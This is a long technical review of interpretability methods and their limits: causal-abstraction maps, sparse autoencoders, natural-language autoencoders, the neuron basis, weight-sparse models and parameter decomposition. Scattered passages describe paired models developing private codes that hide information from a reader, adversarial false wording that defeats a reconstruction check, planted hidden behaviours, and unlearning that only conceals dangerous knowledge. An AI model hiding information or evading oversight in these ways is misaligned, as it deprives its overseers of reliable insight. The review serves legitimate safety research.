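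Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find information about the prompt in the activations, the information is still there. But it may be in a form that the model's later layers can't use either. At the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest activations in their tests were only 0.001 apart. A difference that small may be enough to identify a prompt without noticeably affecting the model's answer.

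### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal tests might seem to solve this problem, because they check what the model does with the information. In the earlier example of adding two-digit numbers, a rotation selected the part of the activation to swap between prompts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any invertible map, they can match any network to any algorithm, under five assumptions:

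- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has suitable parts to match with the algorithm's variables, and computes them in a compatible order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

None of these assumptions says that the network uses the algorithm, and the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues supports the second one.

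Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Since every prompt has its own activation, the map can send each activation to a vector whose first coordinate is the carry and whose other coordinates identify the prompt. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1. If we change that coordinate to 0, we get a combination that no prompt produces, so the map can send it back to any unused activation that makes the network answer 32. Such activations exist by the third assumption. The network then appears to use a carry variable, and the map is invertible and loses nothing, but the map computed the carry.

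Sutter and colleagues showed that maps like this can also be learned. In one task, a prompt introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, so the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. They used an invertible neural network as the flexible map. On Pythia models with random weights, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, the map matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. Random models can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

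The largest of these models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores both before and after that point. Rotations gave nearly perfect scores only once the model was fully trained, so their scores better reflected what the model had learned.

Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, maps limited to rotations matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. This seemed to show where the network stored its variables, but flexible maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. Even so, no map scored above about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object, probably because the maps were too small.

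Testing on new examples, the usual safeguard against overfitting, did not expose the false matches when the examples contained familiar names, but it did when the names were new. Testing on a different kind of input can therefore expose a false match, at least in this task.

The other remedy is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no principled way to do so. The restriction might not exclude much. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored nonlinearly. But researchers who searched only with linear maps would have been unlikely to find one.

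### Linear maps can also find false variables

Restricting the maps makes false matches less likely but doesn't rule them out. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this with a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*. A model writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. An added neuron is $-1$ when the subject is masculine and $+1$ when it is feminine, but it has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Another coordinate determines the verb, with $-0.5$ for "is" and $+0.5$ for "are". With the gender neuron first, "the man" is $(-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman" is $(1, -0.5)$.

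Now rotate the space so that one axis, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, lies halfway between the two coordinates. Swapping the value along this axis from "the woman" into "the man" gives

$$h' = h_{\text{man}} + u\,u^\top (h_{\text{woman}} - h_{\text{man}}) = (-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5),$$

and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The rotation has combined a direction that only distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that only steers the output.

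In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour exposes the mistake, because the model also writes "is" after "the woman". Changing the gender coordinate alone would also expose it, but researchers would first have to know which two directions to separate. A false variable that fitted the model's ordinary behaviour would be harder to catch. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found variables of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

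### The right dictionary with the wrong values

An SAE's decoder is much simpler than these maps, since it only adds up directions. But Fumero (2026) argues that an SAE may give the wrong strengths for the features even when it has the correct dictionary and reconstructs every activation exactly (*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, ICLR workshop talk).

In the earlier example of five directions spaced 72 degrees apart, the SAE could return $2.62\,d_1 + 1.62\,d_3$ when the model had used $d_1 + d_2$. The reconstruction error would be zero, but the code would leave out $d_2$, which is active, and include $d_3$, which isn't. The vector of errors in the feature strengths would have length 2.5, compared with 1.4 for the true code itself.

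*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* derives two bounds on such errors. The upper bound limits how wrong the strengths can be, and depends on how much the dictionary's directions overlap and how sparse the code is. A standard calculation shows why these two things matter. Let $v$ be the difference between the true code and the SAE's code, each with at most $k$ active features, and let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between two directions. Then

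$$\|Dv\|^2 \;\geq\; \big(1 - (2k-1)\mu\big)\,\|v\|^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the activations that the two codes produce. If the bracket is well above zero, codes that produce similar activations must be similar. If it is close to zero, the codes can be very different. For example, suppose one feature is active at strength 1, but the SAE's code replaces it with another feature whose direction has a dot product of 0.995 with the correct one. The code then contains the wrong feature, but the squared error is only 1% of the activation's squared length. If the bracket is zero or negative, the inequality doesn't limit how much the codes can differ.

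The lower bound describes error that comes from an unstable encoder and decoder. When the correct dictionary converts the true strengths into an activation, the encoder should return those same strengths. If it returns different ones, they are wrong, however well they reconstruct the activation. The proposed fix is an extra training term that encourages strengths to stay the same when the SAE decodes and re-encodes them. This term reportedly improved recovery on synthetic and real data. The synthetic results are more direct evidence, because researchers rarely know the true strengths in real data.

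More training data may not help, because part of the problem is the SAE training objective. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that this objective can favour merging separate features or splitting single ones even with unlimited data.

Standard evaluations may not reveal such failures either. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines built on random, frozen components, and the baselines matched the trained SAEs on real activations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the features the model uses.

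### Can false text reconstruct an activation?

False details in an NLA's text don't necessarily make the reconstruction worse. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before processing the text. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, although the texts would confuse cats with dogs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires a text to have any connection in meaning with the activation. The warm start and the KL penalty discourage such swaps.

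They also tested whether reconstruction error could be used to tell true claims from false ones. They ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about each text and judge whether they were true. They then deleted the claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But the results were so noisy for individual texts that they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

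One reason may be that false claims can carry true information. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. The claim was false but still pointed towards Korean history. In line with this, deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones.

During training, the NLA's reconstructions improved but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. This is the clearest evidence that a better reconstruction score doesn't mean more truthful text. A claim was more likely to be true if it was about the text's general theme rather than a detail, or if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. These findings cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is thinking could be either more reliable or less.

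Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. This test used a public NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and the score

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - c_0}{1 - c_0},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction, and $c_0$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if making it false lowers the score by more than a set threshold. The NLA scored 0.84, but with a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Almost any detail could be replaced with a false one without much effect on the reconstruction.

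The true share of grounded claims is probably higher, because in a control, Dingeto's method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the method were equally sensitive to specific claims, still only about 7.5% of them would be grounded.

The NLA's score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the text. Linear probes also recovered the gist about three times as accurately as specific facts. Dingeto infers that most of the missing details are absent from the activation. According to the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the details should still be recoverable in principle. But if neither a probe nor the reconstructor can recover them, the verbaliser probably can't either, and the details in its text are likely to be guesses.

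A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on invented stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls *private codes*, false wording that the reconstruction depends on. For example, a verbaliser could write "red" whenever a buyer is in a hurry, and the reconstructor could learn to treat "red" as a sign of haste.

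To confirm this, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. In the parts of the text with private codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded. The codes therefore worked only between models that had trained together.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs and found little evidence of any. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But a good paraphrase keeps a text's claims, including the false ones, so it could leave a private code like Dingeto's intact. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is a better test. Dingeto's codes appeared in very small experiments, though, and may not occur in NLAs for large models.

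### Does the text describe the activation or a guess?

A text can also be true without telling us anything new about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined two older methods, using questions that asked for facts such as a country's currency. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model and prompts it to describe what the activation represents, without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a language model to answer questions about activations.

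For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline and LIT both answered 64% of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline got 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. So a good score on these questions doesn't show that a method has found anything in the activations that wasn't already in the prompt.

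Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the prompt from the activations, and gave the recovered prompt to an ordinary copy of Llama. This two-step method did at least as well as LIT on four of the six types of question. They also found that when the verbaliser had knowledge that the target model lacked, it often answered from that knowledge. An auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the target model had that knowledge too.

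Neither method is an NLA, and an NLA's text also has to allow a good reconstruction. But that requirement may not solve the problem, because the prompt itself encodes the activation exactly. If the verbaliser repeated the prompt, the reconstructor might recompute the activation almost exactly, since it starts as a copy of the target model's own layers. The text would be true and the reconstruction excellent, but an auditor would learn only what was in the prompt.

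*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes it easier to find where an error came from. It first converts an activation into a reconstruction of the source text, which people can inspect. A separate model then answers questions using only that text. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.62 out of 1 on questions about details, compared with 0.53 for the best earlier method. However, more than a quarter of its reconstructions were highly repetitive. When given clinical summaries, it invented patients' names far less often than the earlier methods. But its training rewards recovering the input, so it isn't designed to show what the model that produced the activation inferred from it.

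### What reconstruction can check

Reconstruction is better suited to finding omissions. Suppose an NLA gives the same text for two activations, $a$ and $b$, because the text leaves out whatever distinguishes them. The reconstructor returns the same vector $r$ for both, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|a - r\|^2 + \|b - r\|^2\big) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{4}\|a - b\|^2 .$$

If an explanation omits a large difference between activations $a$ and $b$, the reconstruction error must be large for at least one of them. If both activations have length 1 and both squared errors are at most 0.1, the activations are at most 0.63 apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. If both reconstructions are exact, $a$ and $b$ must be identical.

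Exact reconstruction guarantees that the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, not that a person can. If the text is a prompt, a reader can't calculate the activation from it, and if it is written in a private code, a reader who doesn't know the code will misunderstand it. Checking whether the text is true therefore requires a method that doesn't depend on the reconstructor.

Dingeto used linear probes, which work directly on the activation. On a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 82% of the time, rising to 96% after extra training that made the model keep chosen content in a form that linear probes could read. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who inserted false words into the texts, choosing those that least reduced the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for false claims. The probe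 still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time for the model with extra training, but did no better than chance for the ordinary model.

Such probes can check only for content that researchers chose in advance. Testing claims about what the model does with that content still requires interventions. The perfect scores on random networks are a reason to repeat those interventions on inputs unlike the ones used to find the match.

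## Can a code be both exact and readable?

An exact code has to contain a lot of information, and someone has to read it. *Rate–distortion theory*, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives a minimum for how much. To describe a Gaussian variable of variance $\sigma^2$ with an average squared error of at most $D$, a code needs at least

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

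bits. Each tenfold cut in the error therefore costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 10 \approx 1.66$ bits, however small the error already is. For an activation with 4,096 independent Gaussian dimensions of equal variance, that comes to about 6,800 bits. Reaching an FVE of 0.9 costs 6,800 bits, reaching 0.99 costs 13,600, and reaching 0.999 costs 20,400.

A good language model can compress English to very roughly 4 bits per token, so 6,800 bits is about 1,700 tokens of prose. A reader who wanted an FVE of 0.999 would have to read about 5,100 tokens, or several pages, for one activation at one position.

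Real activations take fewer bits to encode than this. The NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached an FVE of 0.71 with texts of up to about 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 bits. That model's activations have 5,376 dimensions, and if they were Gaussian with equal variances, 2,000 bits would give an FVE of only about 0.40. For a given variance, a Gaussian takes more bits to encode than any other distribution, so any structure in the activations reduces the number of bits needed.

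### What sparsity saves

The dictionary of Ognev and colleagues has 32,768 entries, 128 of which are active for each 2,048-dimensional activation. If an activation really is a sum of 128 dictionary directions, a code must specify which 128 and how strong each one is. There are $\binom{32768}{128}$ possible choices, so specifying one takes about 1,200 bits. Describing each strength with an error of 1% of its variance takes 3.3 bits, or 425 bits for all 128. Ignoring overlaps between directions, the total is about 1,600 bits, compared with 6,800 for a Gaussian activation of the same size. Cutting the error by another factor of ten takes about 210 more bits, instead of the 3,400 needed for the Gaussian.

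The saving applies only to the part of the activation that has this structure. Ognev and colleagues' separate SAEs left about 17% of the variance unexplained. If that remainder were Gaussian and spread evenly over all 2,048 dimensions, cutting it to 1.7% would take another 3,400 bits, twice the length of the whole sparse code, and none of those bits would correspond to anything a person could name. Nobody knows how much of the remainder is like this, but if some of it is, a code becomes less readable as it approaches exactness.

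### Exact to what precision?

As $D$ approaches zero, $R(D)$ grows without limit, so no finite code can describe a continuous variable exactly. Computers round each number, often to 16 bits, so a code can be lossless only in the sense that it recovers all of those bits.

Many of those bits are of little interest. Adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics processor can change the last digits of the sum, and many models work almost as well with their activations rounded to 8 bits. A claim that a code is lossless should therefore include a precision. One sensible choice is the coarsest rounding that leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but this standard is functional, so it holds only for tested inputs.

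The number of bits is only part of the obstacle. The prompt is an exact code too, and at 500 tokens it takes at most 8,500 bits, but the decoder has to compute the activations from it. A fair comparison between codes has to count the decoder's complexity as well as the code's length.

### Description length instead of sparsity

This is the idea behind *minimum description length*, a principle from statistics. It prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits, counting both the explanation itself and whatever else is needed to recover the data from it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied this principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. They treat an SAE as a way of sending someone an activation, and judge the SAE by how many bits must be sent for a given accuracy.

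Sparsity is a poor substitute for description length. A numbered table of activations is the sparsest possible code because only one entry is active at a time, but if the table has a billion entries, the sender needs 30 bits to specify which one. Adding entries increases the number of bits needed, so description length penalises very wide dictionaries, while sparsity doesn't.

In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, the usual penalty on total strength is lower for a dictionary with nine entries such as "blue square" than for one with six separate properties. Counting bits removes this advantage. If all nine combinations are equally common and every strength is 1, sending a colour and a shape takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ bits, the same as the $\log_2 9$ bits needed to send one of nine combinations. The receiver also needs a copy of the dictionary, so the six-entry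 dictionary takes fewer bits in total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest descriptions contained substantial line segments. Dictionaries of whole memorised digits and dictionaries of tiny fragments both gave longer descriptions. The researchers also argue that short descriptions are not enough for readability, because people need to understand each feature separately and then combine what they have understood. An ordinary compressed file, for example, is short, but changing one bit can change the meaning of everything after it.

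MNIST is a much easier case than a language model, since anyone can see that a line segment is a sensible part of a digit. The method is also still a way of choosing among lossy codes. It helps researchers better decide how much detail is worth the bits, but it does not remove the error.

### A code the model already contains

There is one code for the residual stream that nobody has to train, because the stream is already a sum. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron in an MLP contributes its activation times one fixed vector. After layer $L$ the stream is therefore

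$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell \le L} \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell \le L} \sum_i a_{\ell,i}\, w_{\ell,i},$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding of the input token, $a_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $w_{\ell,i}$ is its output vector, a column of one of the model's weight matrices. (Some older models also add a constant.) There is no residual error and, for the MLPs, no need for error nodes in a circuit.

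The equation also avoids the ambiguity of learned dictionaries, because researchers can read the strengths off as the model runs, whereas an SAE has to infer them from $h_L$.

The exact code is hard to read because it is long. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so halfway through the network, 229,376 neurons have contributed to an activation of 4,096 dimensions. This makes the code 56 times as long as the activation it describes. It is readable only if each neuron means something and most neurons can be ignored most of the time.

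For years, most researchers thought the first condition failed, because single neurons respond to unrelated things, which superposition seemed to explain. Several studies from autumn 2026 challenge that view.

### Do neurons have one job each?

Cammarata claims in the October essay that most neurons in modern language models do. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The word "poles" refers to the two ends of a neuron's range. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers,

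$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot z)\,(u \cdot z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $z$ is the normalised residual stream and $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two ends can respond to different things. Counting poles makes the figure more favourable than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one clear job at each end and no connection between them contributes two clean poles.

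Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron builds on what it already detects as training continues. One neuron at first detected only the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined unrelated things. In another case, quoted by the blogger thezvi, a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings of characters in web addresses. The strings were in Base64, a way of writing data as text, and when decoded they contained words with "pr".

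These stories are persuasive about individual neurons. They also show how much freedom the interpreter has, since a person who searches hard enough for a link between two topics will often find one. Interpreters can guard against this by writing the description down and testing whether it predicts anything new.

### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token.

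They began by checking how many neurons matter at a time. On each pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the MoE neuron activations to zero, and the language-modelling loss rose by 2.9%. Substituting the Gemma Scope SAE on Neuronpedia at one layer of a different and much smaller model raised that model's loss by 3.7%. The neurons did well by comparison, but the remaining 7.8% is still a lot to read. At the same share, Llama 3.1 8B would have about 36,000 neurons left for every token.

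Next they studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron can make its role seem less coherent than it is. They grouped the resulting small circuits into *modes*, each a distinct role for the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

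Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each, and Tigges and colleagues scored the descriptions in several ways:

- *Detection.* A judge model with the description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- *Simulation.* A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Deleting a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting the simulated values in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This test covered only strong activations.
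- *Synthesis.* A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The result of the last test is impressive, because a description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to beat all of them. But the test covers only the neuron's highest activations, and a description can be right about those while being wrong about weaker ones.

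The detection score is easier to misread. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages on which a neuron fires and 5% of those on which it doesn't, and the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand. In 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly pick out 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, and wrongly pick out 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picks will be right. The description still narrows the search a great deal, but 95% accuracy on a balanced test doesn't mean a reader can tell from the description when the neuron will fire.

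The simulation score comes closest to measuring how much a label loses. Neuron activations are exact, but replacing them with the values their labels imply leaves 27% of the repairable damage, even in the range where labels work best. The neuron basis therefore makes the code exact, but the descriptions still introduce some error.

### What neurons add to the stream

A neuron can also look inconsistent because researchers describe its input and ignore its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron in layer 28 is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

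They answer three objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons mix concepts. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once. The second is that the same direction might mean different things at different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the network.

The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still follow how the model recalled it.

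This is a weaker kind of readability than "one neuron, one meaning" implies. If 40 neurons each contribute a little to the answer "Paris", the reader needs a description of all 40 and of how they combine. The 1% figure also comes from sampled cases. If those cases were typical of the 36,000 neurons active on each token, about 360 neurons per token would be adding two unrelated concepts at once.

### Are neurons useful for safety work?

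In the second part of the study, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with tools that researchers have to train. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words their output vectors promote. Neither method needed labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. SAE features similarly tend to do worse than linear probes when labels are available. A single neuron is unlikely to outperform a probe, because the probe can be trained to use any direction in the activation space, while the neuron's direction was not trained for the task.

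Neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods did. The model already uses these vectors to influence its own computation, which may be why they do comparatively better at steering.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This needs no new dictionary, because neurons correspond one to one between the two versions. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them. They then examined models from which developers had tried to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the removal methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

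So an exact code is already useful for some of the purposes people wanted SAEs for. But each of these applications needed only a few neurons, which a search had picked out.

### Objections to the neuron basis

Critics have mostly accepted the observations but disputed their importance. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda called Cammarata's essay interesting but not a significant update. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its example neurons still seem to him to have more than one meaning.

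The headline comparison with earlier work is also misleading. In 2023 OpenAI's automated method could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the estimate for Qwen3-32B is 90%. Thezvi, who admires the work, points out that these figures aren't directly comparable, since both the models and the criteria differ. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the old figure counted neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half the variance in activation, or 5,203 out of about 307,000. The new figure counts poles that seem to have one main function. A neuron with a clear purpose could easily meet the new criterion but fail the old one if its label doesn't predict its exact activation values.

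Weak activations account for much of that gap. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how far down a neuron's range one looks. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. He thinks these weak responses usually add related topics and seldom make the neuron incomprehensible. They may also matter less because, according to Tigges and colleagues, neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range.

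But many weak activations can add up. A thousand neurons that each contribute 0.01 along the same direction have the same effect as one neuron that contributes 10. Leaving out the weak activations also makes the code inexact, and the 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so the effect could be large in rare cases.

The audits are also small compared with the models. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would be 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the methods work on models with secret architectures, but expects at least some of them to. testingthewaters also points out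 that interpretability was supposed to help with behaviour in unexpected situations. A description based on ordinary text may fail in those situations, and the Colorado neuron's rare second mode shows how a label could be right on nearly every input but wrong on an important one.

Older evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image model, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Covering 80% of the variance in one layer took 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. People also found the principal components easier to interpret. Cammarata would probably answer that old image models had architectural faults that made their neurons messy, and the result may not carry over to language models. The comparison is still a useful warning,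 because both codes are exact when complete, but the neurons need 66 times as many parts to reach the same accuracy.

Finally, neurons account for only part of $h_L$. The attention modules add their own vectors, which the neuron descriptions don't cover. These vectors are also exact sums. Each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a module) adds a transformed copy of the vector at each position so far, weighted by how strongly it attends to that position. With 32 heads and a 500-token prompt, that makes 16,000 terms at the last position in a single layer. Explaining the weights would require analysing how each head compares positions, which a list of neurons doesn't describe.

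### Training a model to be readable

If existing models have too many active parts to read, researchers could train different models. Anthropic made an early attempt with an activation function called SoLU. With SoLU, a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, but the change may have made some other features harder to find.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went much further. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, in the most extreme case all but about one in a thousand. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a reader to follow. For each of a set of simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value.

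One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task works in two steps. First, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Then an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. Every part of this explanation is a part of the model itself, so no learned dictionary is needed. At a similar level of performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

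The loss here is in the model's performance, because making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Current hardware also handles scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way soon.

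Interpreting a sparse model also explains only that model. To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps, or *bridges*, that convert the activations of one into those of the other at every layer. Their results are preliminary. The bridges are also approximate, so using them to understand an existing model reintroduces reconstruction error.

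### Dividing up the weights

Unlike the codes so far, which describe activations, *parameter decomposition* describes the model's weights. It tries to write them as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the model needs for any given input. The weights are the same for every input, so if the parts add up to the original weights, together they account for everything the model can do, including on untried prompts.

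Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025. In their version each part was as large as the whole model, so a decomposition into a thousand parts needed a thousand times the memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made it cheaper in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They write each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where every part reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The neuron basis is a special case, because the matrix that contains the neurons' output vectors is exactly such a sum with one part per neuron. The new method lets a part span several neurons, which should help if the model has spread one mechanism across them.

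Training has several goals. One is to make the parts sum to the original matrix. Another is to make as few parts as possible count as important on each input. For this a small network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every part, and the method multiplies the part by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c,$$

with $r_c$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A part with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, and the model's output should stay the same regardless.

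Scaling parts by random amounts can reveal effects that deletion misses. Suppose two parts contribute 5 and $-5$ to the same place. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only tested deletion might rate both as unimportant, although each has a large effect. If the method scales them by 0.9 and 0.2 instead, they contribute $4.5 - 1 = 3.5$. This changes the output, so training can no longer rate them as unimportant.

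Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method mainly on toy models with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms better than the earlier version did. Christensen and Riggs (2025) adapted it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They found the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and in GPT-2 small they found parts that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. These results fall far short of a complete and readable account of GPT-2 small, which is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

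An exact sum also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Any matrix can be split into simple parts in infinitely many ways, and a random split adds up exactly but explains nothing. A split is informative if only a few parts matter on each input, which researchers can test only on the inputs they have. A part that seems unimportant on every training text might implement a backdoor. The split would still include that part, whereas an SAE can leave a feature in its residual error, but a reader would have to recognise what the part does without ever seeing it used.

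### Where each route puts the loss

| Route | What can be exact | Where the loss goes | How large it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing, unless the residual error is kept | The code, then the labels | About 17% of the variance for Ognev and colleagues' separate SAEs |
| All of a model's neurons | The MLPs' contributions | The labels | 27% of repairable damage remains, at strong activations |
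| Only the strongest neurons | Nothing | The code, then the labels | Loss up 2.9% after removing 92.2% of activations |
| Weight-sparse model | The same as for neurons, but in a new model | Performance and computing cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Parameter decomposition | The sum of the parts | The choice of important parts, the labels and the cost of training | Unknown for large models |

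The figures measure different things on different models, so they can't be used to rank the routes. But they show that the labels are a problem for nearly every route. Even in a weight-sparse model, the statement that a neuron "responds to any quotation mark" is a person's summary of its behaviour and could be wrong for some input.

The loss is also easier to detect in some places than in others. An SAE's residual error is available for every activation, so a monitor can at least tell when it is unusually large. A developer who trains a weight-sparse model can measure the lost performance before anyone relies on the model. When a label is wrong, the neuron's value is still exact and the equation for the stream still balances, so a reader can discover the error only by testing the label on an input where it fails.

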